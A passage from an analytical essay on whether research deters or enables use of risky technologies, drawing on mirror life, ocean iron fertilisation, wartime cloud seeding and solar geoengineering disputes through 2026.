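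In December 2024, 38 scientists published "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. If so, the bacteria could cause fatal infections and spread widely. The scientists thought making such bacteria was at least a decade away. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life, and funders should not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not want to stop most work on mirror molecules.

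The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks. This is much better evidence that research can deter than anything in the history of biological weapons, because people who wanted to build something examined its likely effects, found a hazard and stopped before building it.

Several things made it easy to stop work towards mirror organisms. No company sold them, few laboratories were trying to make them, and researchers expected mirror molecules to provide many of the same benefits. The scientists who studied the danger could also end their own projects, whereas the biologists who studied Project Chariot had to persuade the agency that wanted the harbour. And the possible harm was so great that a plausible argument that it could happen was enough reason to stop. Plowshare's engineers could measure fallout and try to reduce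 it, but nobody could responsibly release mirror bacteria to see how far they spread.

Theoretical analysis cannot settle how dangerous mirror life would be, and some scientists dispute the need for broad limits. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror versions of enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a distant and uncertain danger does not justify halting work on mirror molecules. At meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, researchers discussed where to set limits. This is hardest to decide for tools that would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring the creation of a mirror organism closer.

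UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror-life research. No government has yet outlawed the research, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about a ban. The warning has therefore affected grants and some researchers' plans within two years, but nobody has tested whether it would stop a laboratory that has its own money and wants to go ahead.

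The analysis itself added little to anyone's ability to make a mirror organism, although it had to describe the remaining obstacles, which can show others what to work on. Most of the ability will come from research on mirror molecules that people pursue for other reasons. A study without experiments can persuade scientists not to take the final step of making the organism, but this other research may keep making that step easier.

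### The price of a public warning

Warnings that reach funders also reach people who might want to do harm, and people who test AI models' knowledge of biology face the same problem. The journalist Alan Cullison described one case in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), based on files from a computer the group had used in Kabul. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda never carried out a mass attack with these weapons.

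In the October 1969 meeting, Kissinger observed that high-level interest in a weapon can raise its priority, and he regarded the low priority of biological weapons as a kind of unspoken arms control. But silence also carries risks, since Adamala and other well-meaning scientists might have kept working towards a mirror cell if nobody had raised the alarm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a public warning cuts the chance that a well-meaning laboratory creates a mirror bacterium from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If one in ten such bacteria would escape, the warning lowers the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. It would do net harm if it raised the chance of a deliberate release by more than that. The chance of a deliberate release depends on how many people could act on the warning, so publicity is least risky while nobody can yet build the technology. The mirror-life scientists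 gave their warning at least a decade before that point, by their own estimate, whereas the bird flu dispute became public when the viruses already existed and the methods were awaiting publication.

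## Programme histories: fertilising the ocean and modifying the weather

Unlike making a mirror organism, fertilising the ocean is already possible for anyone with a ship and a few tonnes of iron sulphate, a common farm fertiliser. Large parts of the Southern Ocean and the Pacific have plenty of nitrate but few algae, because the algae lack iron. In the late 1980s the oceanographer John Martin proposed adding iron. Algae take up carbon as they grow, and the surface water then absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. When the algae die, some sink. Carbon that sinks below about 500 to 1,000 metres can stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more.

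Like digging with nuclear explosives, this was something people could try without further research, so it is another fair test of whether research deters use.

### What thirteen experiments measured

*Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) reviews the thirteen experiments that scientists carried out between 1993 and 2009. In each, a ship released dissolved iron sulphate over a patch of 25 to 300 square kilometres, and the scientists followed the patch for 10 to 40 days.

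Algae usually multiplied when researchers fertilised the ocean. In the equatorial Pacific in 1995, chlorophyll, the green pigment scientists use to measure algae, rose 27-fold in about a week. It rose as much in the north-west Pacific in 2001. But when researchers repeated the 2001 experiment three years later, in almost the same place and season, chlorophyll rose only about fourfold, probably because the water held five times as many of the small animals that eat algae.

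Far less of the carbon reached deep water. Only one experiment, EIFEX in the Southern Ocean in 2004, clearly sent extra carbon there. For the first 24 days, the carbon sinking out of the top 100 metres stayed at about 340 milligrams per square metre per day. Between days 28 and 32 it rose to a peak of about 1,690, and at least half of the extra algae sank to 1,000 metres. Many other teams stopped measuring too early to see anything similar. One 1999 experiment lasted 13 days, but satellites could still detect its bloom more than 40 days after the first iron went in. But the LOHAFEX team measured for 40 days in 2009 and still found no extra sinking carbon. The water there lacked the silicate needed by diatoms, the glass-shelled algae most likely to sink.

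The side effects were mostly small or uncertain. Decaying algae can release nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, and models suggest that this would cancel between 5 and 18 per cent of the benefit in the Southern Ocean. Some of the blooms consisted largely of a diatom that can produce a nerve poison, domoic acid. Two teams looked for the poison and found none, but later tests on stored samples from two other experiments implied levels high enough to harm coastal wildlife. Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), who include Yoon, want new trials. When they discuss measurements from the experiments in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, they mention only the two teams that found no poison. The omission is a small example of why people without a stake should also read the evidence.

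### Did the results cool official interest?

Bodansky and Parker, in their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, describe the iron fertilisation experiments as a case of research deterring use. They write that the tests cast doubt on the method, major policy reports became less favourable to it, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon. They cite a study of experts who favour using several kinds of carbon removal, in which fewer than 10 per cent wanted to include iron fertilisation. They argue that without the field tests, a panicked government might have used the method.

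Some evidence supports them. Early models suggested that massive fertilisation could lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by as much as 107 parts per million in a century, but later, more realistic models put the figure nearer 33. BRINK News reports that a US National Academy of Sciences committee was comfortable with most proposals for capturing and storing carbon, but thought iron fertilisation needed much more study.

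The timing fits their account less well. Twelve of the thirteen experiments were over by 2007, when companies such as Climos and GreenSea Venture were promoting fertilisation of areas of 10,000 square kilometres to earn carbon credits, despite the disappointing results. Governments then intervened through the London Convention and its Protocol, two treaties on dumping waste at sea. In 2008 the member states agreed to allow only legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for judging each proposal. Research helped restrain the companies because it left so much uncertain that regulators had little reason to let anyone sell the method, but it had this effect only because regulators had the authority to refuse.

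In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company backed by the village of Old Massett on Canada's Pacific coast, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the sea west of the Haida Gwaii islands. It hoped to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. Even if only a fifth of that weight was iron, the company used five times as much iron as the largest scientific experiment. Its chief scientist, the American businessman Russ George, had led an earlier company that gave up a similar plan in 2008. The public learned of the release only in October.

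Yoon and colleagues suggest that a lack of research may have encouraged the release. They say scientific institutions avoided new experiments for fear of bad publicity, which left ocean fertilisation to people willing to break the rules. That is possible, but a company hoping for salmon and carbon credits might have gone ahead even if scientists had kept experimenting. The account also weakens Bodansky and Parker's argument, because it implies that controversy, and not only poor results, stopped the experiments.

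In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that bans ocean fertilisation except for research with a permit. The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and few had done so a decade later. The United States has never joined the Protocol, although it belongs to the older London Convention.

The 2010 procedure resembles what the social scientist Duncan McLaren called for in a reply to Bodansky and Parker, published in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention*. He rejected the choice between a ban and unregulated research, and wanted research to go ahead under binding international standards agreed beforehand. The rules for iron fertilisation allowed research, but more than a decade followed without any large experiment.

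### Iron returns

The pause began to end in 2022, when oceanographers founded Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions (ExOIS), a non-profit research group. According to its own slides, the group grew to more than 60 members at 37 institutions in nine countries. In 2023 an open letter signed by over 200 scientists called for field tests of ways to remove carbon using the ocean (*A Letter from 200+ World Scientists on Advancing Responsible Research and Development*, reposted by carbondioxide-removal.eu). ExOIS published a research programme in 2024, and Scientific American reported that its members hoped to begin trials over as much as 10,000 square kilometres of the north-east Pacific as soon as 2026. The companies whose plans helped to bring about the restrictions had wanted to fertilise an area of that size in 2007.

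Buesseler and colleagues now call for trials that cover more than 1,000 square kilometres and last at least three to six months, long enough to watch a bloom die and see where its carbon goes. They write that the earlier experiments were designed to test whether iron makes algae grow, and could not properly measure how well or how durably it removes carbon. If they are right, the results that Bodansky and Parker say discouraged policymakers did not establish whether iron fertilisation works as a way to remove carbon, which is what mattered for policy.

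The new trials also mix research with development. Buesseler and colleagues call their plan partly "an engineering exercise" meant to strengthen the wanted effects and reduce the unwanted ones. They intend to publish the methods that others would need to fertilise the ocean on a scale that affects the climate, if society chooses to. The plan includes points at which the work could stop. But they also note that the method may cost less than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, so little would prevent somebody from using it "with or without good science". This is their best argument for research, since ignorance would not prevent use, but it is also a reason to worry about publishing better methods.

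Some advocates think the science is already settled. Toro (2026), in *Natural experiments prove phytoplankton carbon removal works*, points to dust storms, volcanoes and other natural events that add minerals to the ocean. Yoon and colleagues had already warned against reasoning directly from such cases. The natural sites they reviewed receive iron slowly and continuously from deeper water, whereas a ship adds a large dose all at once.

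By September 2026, the revival had progressed to setting common rules. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) announced a group that will share information and set standards for research on ocean iron. Iron fertilisation therefore seems to have been postponed rather than deterred, although no government has committed to large-scale use and the outcome is still open. The delay may have been valuable in itself, because anyone who tries again will have better instruments and will have to deal with rules that did not exist in 2007.

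### Cloud seeding goes to war

Cloud seeding, an attempt to make clouds produce rain or snow, began at the American company General Electric in 1946. Vincent Schaefer found that dry ice turned the mist in a laboratory freezer into ice crystals, and his colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon got the same result with silver iodide. Many clouds contain water droplets that stay liquid below freezing point. Silver iodide crystals have a structure much like that of ice, so they help the droplets freeze, grow and fall.

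The US armed forces began paying for General Electric's cloud-seeding research in 1947. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at the company, made sweeping claims for cloud seeding, which the government's Weather Bureau doubted. Farmers and power companies hired cloud seeders before the dispute was settled, and by the early 1950s commercial operators were seeding clouds over about a tenth of the United States.

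Proving that seeding works is hard because nobody knows how much rain a seeded cloud would have produced without seeding. Suppose seeding adds 10 per cent to a storm's rainfall, and the standard deviation of rainfall between storms is as large as the average. A simple randomised trial would need about 1,600 seeded storms and 1,600 unseeded ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Few programmes could afford a trial of that size. One of the more careful trials, in Missouri in the early 1960s, found less rain on the days when aircraft seeded the clouds.

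Research did eventually end one use of cloud seeding. From 1962, the US government's Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes to try to weaken them. In 1969, Hurricane Debbie's winds fell by about 30 per cent after one day of seeding, which looked like success. Later observations showed that hurricanes often weaken like this on their own and contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect. The project closed in 1983.

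The military accepted much weaker evidence. In October 1966 it tested cloud seeding over Laos, and defence officials considered the test a success because most of the seeded clouds rained, although clouds in that region often rain without seeding. In March 1967 the Air Force began regular flights, known as Operation Popeye, to lengthen the rainy season over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. The aim was to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings. Crews flew about 2,600 missions through July 1972, using silver iodide flares that a Navy weapons laboratory in California had developed.

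Very few people knew about the flights. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed the programme in 1971, and Seymour Hersh described it in detail in the New York Times on 3 July 1972, two days before it ended. A year later the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a resolution urging a treaty against environmental warfare. When defence officials briefed senators in secret in 1974, they estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but admitted that after more than five years of use they could not measure precisely how much it had hindered the enemy.

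The United States and the Soviet Union proposed matching draft treaties in 1975. The resulting Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977 and came into force the next year. It forbids member states to damage one another by manipulating the environment if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, so lawyers can still argue over whether a smaller rainmaking campaign would break the treaty. The convention does not restrict research or peaceful use.

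Research enabled use in this case, because the rainmaking campaign would not have happened without the laboratory work and the flares. The ban came about because journalists and senators objected to what the military had done, not because of any finding about whether seeding worked. Rainmaking was also an easy weapon to give up because it had not clearly achieved anything.

### Who pays, and who judges

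Civilian cloud seeding continued despite the scandal and doubts about whether it worked. In 2003 the US National Research Council found no convincing proof that deliberate weather modification was effective. By then, federal spending on the research had fallen from about $20 million a year in the late 1970s to less than $500,000, but states, water agencies and power companies kept paying for seeding. Better evidence came only in 2017, when radar in Idaho recorded lines of snow forming behind seeding aircraft. This showed that seeding can work in some winter clouds, but not that it was worth the money. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that nine states used cloud seeding and that estimates of the extra rain or snow ranged from nothing to 20 per cent.

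Publishing weak results isn't enough to stop people using a technology. Customers of civilian cloud seeding carried on despite its weak published results because seeding was cheap and a drought was expensive. Uncertainty held back iron fertilisation, since the states in the London treaties could withhold permission until somebody produced better evidence. Over Laos, the organisation that wanted to use seeding as a weapon paid for the test, judged the result and kept it secret, so sceptics couldn't object until the war was nearly over.

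The new iron researchers seem to understand the risk of having a financial stake in their own results. ExOIS (2025) states that the group does not sell carbon credits, though it is seeking both private and public money. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which houses the group, supports research on ocean carbon removal but does not endorse large-scale use (*WHOI position statement on mCDR research*). State of the Planet's *New Report* (2026) describes a National Academies study which found that private companies had already begun selling credits for ocean carbon removal. The study looked most closely at adding alkaline minerals to seawater, and found that developers count emissions from their own operations too inconsistently to compare methods easily.

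Someone who buys a carbon credit to meet a climate target never handles the carbon, and gains as much as the seller from a generous estimate of how much has sunk. The gas from Project Plowshare did not create this problem, because customers could refuse gas with tritium in it and had good reason to.

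## Solar geoengineering research and its restriction, 2021 to 2026

For decades most climate scientists avoided solar geoengineering, largely because they feared that talk of a quick remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan, who says the subject has been "pretty taboo for a long time". The taboo weakened in 2006 with Paul Crutzen's article on sulphur injection. Crutzen wrote that it would be best to cut emissions so much that nobody needed the method, but he doubted that this would happen. Papers on the subject then multiplied. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) reports that one collaboration among climate modellers, begun in 2011, has produced 170 peer-reviewed publications.

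In March 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended a federal research programme costing $100 million to $200 million over five years. It wanted the programme to have "exit ramps", rules agreed in advance for ending the work if the findings gave good reason to stop. No federal programme on that scale followed, and most disputes since then have been about attempts to work outdoors.

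### A cancelled flight and a campaign for non-use

SCoPEx, the Harvard project whose Swedish flight met such opposition in 2021, had begun in 2015 with money from foundations and philanthropists. If the equipment test had gone well, a second balloon would have released one or two kilograms of mineral dust so the team could see how it spread and reflected light. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the first flight, and Harvard abandoned SCoPEx in 2024.

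The legal scholar Edward Parson, who supports research, examined the objections in Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*. He found only one local complaint, which was that the team had planned to consult residents before the second flight but not before the first. The other objections were about what solar geoengineering might one day do to the world. Some 650 balloons had been launched from the site since 1978 without similar protests. Parson thinks the objectors were claiming a veto over research anywhere.

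Parson also describes a double bind. Finding out whether research leads to reckless use requires doing some research and watching what happens, but opponents regard that research as the source of the danger. When neither side has enough evidence to persuade the other, the default option prevails, which in Sweden was not to fly. His point also applies in the other direction, since a government that funded research by default would not have to prove that doing so was safe.

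In January 2022 a group of academics proposed an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers signed the proposal. The campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, gives two main reasons: today's international institutions cannot govern the technology fairly and effectively, and its risks are unacceptable. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or help to normalise it. The proposal names no conditions for lifting these restrictions, so SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* describes it as a ban in practice.

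Research somewhat strengthened the campaign's case. One large modelling project, summarised by Poulin, found that aerosol injection could offset the warming in a high-emissions future but could also have extreme effects on rainfall and temperature in some regions. The argument about institutions, which no measurement of aerosols could settle, still has supporters. In November 2026, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) announced a study concluding that international law weighs against solar geoengineering.

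The proposed terms would also leave companies free to work indoors with their own money, though they would have much less to gain without patents or government customers.

### Sulphur over Mexico, salt water in California

The start-up Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to fund balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. It launched its first balloons from Mexico in 2022 without official approval, and in 2023 the Mexican government announced that it intended to ban such activity. This led the company to move its launches to Nevada and California. When the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information in April 2025, Make Sunsets disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons of the gas in total, about a hundredth of the amount planned for one of the small research flights that Reflective proposes. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026.

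In early 2024, University of Washington researchers fitted out a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to spray fine droplets of salt water and study how they might brighten clouds over the sea. The city council learned of the work from the New York Times. City officials halted it, and the council later voted unanimously against letting it resume, although consultants had found no measurable health risk to people nearby. *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the vote to the project's secrecy rather than to opposition to the idea. The university has announced no plans for further outdoor work.

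### Two attempts at the United Nations

Switzerland tried twice to get the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment. In 2019 the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the first draft. According to Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (2024), both countries wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to do any such assessment, and the United States objected to language about precaution.

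The second draft, in February 2024, dealt only with solar geoengineering and proposed a group of scientific experts. This time African countries, led by Djibouti, opposed it. They preferred a repository to which governments and others could submit information, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign's own account, *African Countries Call for the Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering*. Negotiators reduced the text to exploring options for collecting existing information voluntarily, according to Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024). Negotiators still could not agree, and Switzerland withdrew the draft.

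Observers disagree about what this meant. Olaf Corry, a political scientist who attended, calls the draft "deliberately modest" in the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, present the African position as a call for non-use, but Biermann helped to found the non-use campaign. The outcome neither restricted nor endorsed research, but some of the governments most worried about the technology had turned down an official scientific review that might have supported their worries. They may have feared that the review would make the idea respectable whatever its findings.

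### State bans and chemtrails

Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Violating Florida's law is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000 and up to five years in prison. The state's public airports must also report monthly on aircraft equipped to disperse substances that could alter the climate, or lose state funding, according to Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs controversial chemtrails legislation*.

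Many supporters of such laws believe the false chemtrail theory, which holds that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that governments spray in secret. Poulin cites a 2017 study in which at least 10 per cent of Americans thought the theory completely true. E&E News' *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering* quotes experts who trace many of the bills to the theory. The sponsor of Florida's law gave a more sober justification, that official reports would "separate fact from fiction".

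Legislators also have motives that don't depend on false beliefs. In a paper written for Texas, University of Houston Law Center (2026) reports that some conservative legislators worry about unauthorised releases over private property and about states' rights. Aton (2026), in *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*, links the growing number of bills to the arrival of start-ups. A legislator could conclude from reading about Make Sunsets, without believing any conspiracy theory, that somebody is releasing sulphur into the sky without permission.

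The bills seem to have produced few new laws in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills in 29 states during the year's legislative session, one of which passed, but does not name that law. At the end of July, SRM360 still listed only the three earlier bans, so the new law may be a narrower measure or one aimed at cloud seeding. Arizona's legislature passed a ban on solar geoengineering, but it was vetoed, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1278/H.B. 2042*. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) finds that 37 states and the federal government have considered bans since 2023.

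The Federation, which wants more research, points out that nobody in Florida was doing what the state banned. The laws could still discourage future experiments. The University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026) proposes that states require permits for significant outdoor work and strictly limit deployment. This would resemble the stage gates that Callies recommended.

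### Restriction without bad news

None of these restrictions followed from an experiment that revealed a danger. In Alameda, the only finding that reached the council was reassuring, but it stopped the test anyway. These cases give little support to the claim that research deters use by exposing faults, but the claim has barely been tested, because opponents stopped most of the experiments before they could find anything.

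Research did deter in another way, when news of a planned experiment brought opponents together and they stopped it. Such opposition could make harmful use rarer, but it would also stop a sound technology, because it does not depend on what the research finds. It works best against groups that are easy to pressure, such as universities, which have reputations to protect and usually need a known site and permission. It was less effective against Make Sunsets, which needed only a few balloons and another launch site to continue.

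### Britain starts again

Britain's three projects had been over for seven years when Bodansky and Parker cited the country as evidence against a slippery slope. Parker had a stake in the question because he was then running the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, the partnership that had once warned of a scientific lobby. The partnership is now called the Degrees Initiative and, according to Poulin, funds 170 researchers on 37 projects in developing countries.

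ARIA's programme has since weakened their example. Poulin counts 26 projects running until 2029, up from the 22 ARIA first announced, and converts the budget to about $78 million. Britain is therefore spending more than three-quarters of the minimum the National Academies proposed for the United States.

Like the cases Callies cites, the earlier projects show only that research does not always lead to deployment. They were a weak test of whether research builds momentum toward deployment, because three small grants could not have created much of a constituency. None of the projects ended because researchers discovered that the method was dangerous. The balloon and hose test ended because of the patent dispute and doubts about its governance, so the British pause was not a case of research deterring use.

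A better test will come when ARIA's current funding runs out. If its scientists have found a serious fault by then and the funding continues anyway, critics will have much stronger evidence of a slippery slope than the British case has provided so far. If ARIA instead closes the programme because of such a fault, Bodansky and Parker will have the example they wanted in 2021.

### Stardust

The Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions has raised nearly as much as ARIA is spending. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) puts the total at $75 million since 2023, including the $60 million that Talati mentioned. Stardust hopes governments will pay it to spray millions of tons of particles into the stratosphere. In 2023 it showed investors a plan for full-scale global deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation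 no longer reflects its thinking, and its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says it will not deploy anything until governments authorise it.

Stardust's work differs from open-ended research because the company would have nothing to sell if it found its only product useless. ARIA can report that a method is useless and still claim to have done its job. Yedvab says governments will consider the technology only if somebody has "proved it to be safe, practical, and controllable", and that Stardust has taken on this task.

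For a long time outsiders could not judge Stardust's progress. In 2025, when the company had published none of its research, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, had promised to publish all of it. Scientists who wanted to study the technology had to sign nondisclosure agreements. In May 2026 Stardust released six papers, most of them written with university researchers. Its particle is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and is half a thousandth of a millimetre across. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate, which should reflect more sunlight.

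Within days, scientists were pointing out weaknesses, which SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected:

- David Keith liked the work on coatings. But he thought the company was still "a few orders of magnitude" away from being able to disperse the particles in practice, and he saw no reason to believe they would be safer than sulphates.
- Ali Akherati, of Reflective, noted that Stardust had measured chemical reactions at room temperature, whereas the stratosphere is far colder. Sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would also condense on the particles, and their surfaces would then behave much like the sulphates they are meant to replace.
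- Sandro Vattioni, who studies solid particles himself, found some of the papers good but thought others showed gaps in basic chemistry.

Akherati's employer plans research on sulphates, so he is not a neutral judge of an alternative, but any laboratory could check the objection about temperature. The episode supports part of the case for research, because publication let people with no stake in the company find faults that its investors might have missed. It is unclear whether those faults will deter anyone. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) shows that the company was still looking for government customers in September. Its reported funding had not grown since May.

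It is still unclear what outdoor work Stardust has done. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the 2023 presentation mentioned low-altitude tests with "test particles". The company later described these as equipment checks with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. It also considered flying a modified jet at 18 kilometres and exposing the particles to outside air drawn into the aircraft. According to later reporting, it has no current plans for outdoor tests.

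Stardust has meanwhile tried to influence the rules. In April 2026 it published a 14-page paper setting out its own safety principles, which Hiar (2026) describes in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Talati objected that the company cannot define safety for itself and then certify that it has met the definition. Politico Pro's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* reports on the company's undisclosed approaches to American lawmakers. On 3 December, Kushnir (2026) and three co-authors, including Amyad Spector, a founder of Stardust, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision about the technology would require. The argument may be sound, but it would also give governments a reason to buy particles before deciding whether to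 cool the planet.

### Did the opposition push research into companies?

Some supporters of public research think the lack of it encouraged private companies to enter the field. Quentin Scott, of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, told SRM360 that private companies had filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to invest. The order of events is consistent with this view, since opponents stopped Harvard's flight in 2021, Make Sunsets launched its first balloons in 2022, and Stardust began raising money in 2023. Yoon and colleagues suggested something similar about the rogue iron release off Canada.

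But the order of events is nearly all the evidence there is. Neither company took over the cancelled experiments. Make Sunsets releases gas to sell credits, and former Israeli government physicists founded Stardust to develop a product. Their investors were betting that warming would become bad enough for governments to pay for relief. A Harvard balloon in the stratosphere would not obviously have weakened that bet, and might have improved it by making the idea more familiar. Academic research also continued. Keith, who helped lead the Harvard project, now runs a programme at the University of Chicago, and ARIA began funding British universities while Stardust was raising its largest sum.

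It is easier to show that private activity led to restriction. Mexico acted because of Make Sunsets, and the start-ups helped prompt some of the American bills, which would also bind universities. Opposition to public research probably left the companies with fewer independent results to contend with. If university teams had spent these years measuring how solid particles behave in cold, thin air, Stardust would have found it harder to keep its claims private for so long.

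### Reykjavik, and Tang's signs

In mid-October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field starting to emerge "from the shadows", though still divided over money, governance and deployment. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a two-year-old programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted the meeting. Its director, Joshua Elliott, attributed the growing interest to the failure to limit warming and the second election of Donald Trump, both of which have little to do with the findings of earlier research.

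The meeting also looked like a research constituency organising itself. The organisers called it a milestone in "field-building" and hoped participants would agree on shared priorities (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026, *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*). ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists Reflective, SRM360 and the Federation of American Scientists among its partners. These organisations supply much of the public information about the field, which is a reason to compare their accounts with the critics'.

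Talati's organisation, DSG, also took part and was uneasy afterwards. Its *Big ambitions, bigger questions* reports "a palpable sense of momentum", pressure from some participants to move faster with fewer constraints, and the rapid arrival of people with financial interests. Participants from poorer and more vulnerable countries were a small minority.

Tang's five pathways from research to deployment help to sort out how much of this is evidence of a slope.

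| Pathway | Evidence for it by late 2026 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling or sunk costs | Little so far | Keith thinks Stardust's particles are far from practical |
| Normalisation | Large meetings, more public money | No UN agreement, three state bans |
| Shifting power | A company that lobbies and drafts its own safety rules | Governments still control any large deployment |
| Hype | Claims of safety that go beyond the measurements | Scientists quickly disputed them |
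| Incremental progress | Reflective's plan for larger and larger tests | Teams have completed only three of 14 outdoor experiments on SRM360's list |

Hype is the clearest of these, and it comes mainly from one company. Normalisation has occurred, but unevenly. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that in September a leading scientist argued that governments should treat the method as a serious option, which few people would have said in public twenty years ago. But there were also more attempts to ban it in this period than in any before. Incremental progress has barely begun, because opponents have prevented most of the tests.

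Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could stop Stardust if they wanted to. The company's prospects therefore depend on how governments would act under pressure.

### Rehearsing the decision

ARIA has funded a project to find out, led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, with universities and other partners. The project began with four scenarios set in 2036, which more than 250 officials, scientists, campaigners and members of the public helped develop. The centre's *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents them as a way for policymakers to test their plans. In one scenario, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In another, a country accuses a rival of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the accusation.

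Danielle Young, a political scientist at the University of Leeds, then ran three two-day crisis simulations. The 35 participants included academics, campaigners and policy experts. They played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and limits on what it could accept.

The players did not agree on rules for stratospheric aerosol injection in any of the three simulations. ARIA reports that the players representing scientists struggled to be heard, especially in the early stages, and that misinformation spread unchecked. Countries that could not produce or verify their own evidence could not negotiate on equal terms. According to the headline of a Polish news article, *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (Kowal, 2026), the simulations led to war, but ARIA mentions only the failure to agree in its own account.

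These results count against the view that research will deter harmful use, but the exercise's design made conflict likely. The organisers built in present-day rivalries. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), their description of a conference session on the method, says they wanted to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". The players, most of whom were not officials, risked nothing by refusing to compromise. No comparison group gave scientists a stronger formal role, so the exercises can't show whether that would have given the evidence more weight.

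ARIA also has a stake in the lessons. Symes concludes that the world needs more independent research, monitoring and expertise, which his agency funds. Möller and Young disclose in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that ARIA funds part of Young's research time.

Players representing governments exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home, a result that reflects the funder's outlook less than the others do. ARIA, Reflective and Stardust all say their current work falls short of deployment, and a government that wanted to go further could say the same until its programme was quite large.

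## What counts of many cases show, and how they mislead

No government has yet deployed solar geoengineering, so evidence on how often research leads to use has to come from other technologies. The simplest method is to count the technologies people have studied and see how many they went on to use. Callies does this for medicines and reports that only one compound in nine gets from research to development.

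Reviews of the drug industry give a similar figure for a later stage. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I, the first trials in people, are approved by a regulator. *Need for NAMs* collected 60 estimates of the failure rate since 1963 from 25 publications, and only one was as low as 60 to 70 per cent. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that some of the work behind the 10 per cent figure covered short periods or used a biased method to estimate how many drugs move from one phase to the next. They instead compared the number of compounds entering Phase I with the number that the American regulator approved.

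All these figures measure how hard it is to make a medicine that works, is safe and earns money. A drug that fails because it does nothing is weak evidence about whether people give up technologies that work but are dangerous. A company also can't normally sell a new drug without testing it, so *u*, the chance of use without research, is close to zero, and trials can only raise the chance of use. Every approved drug is therefore a case of research enabling use, however many others fail.

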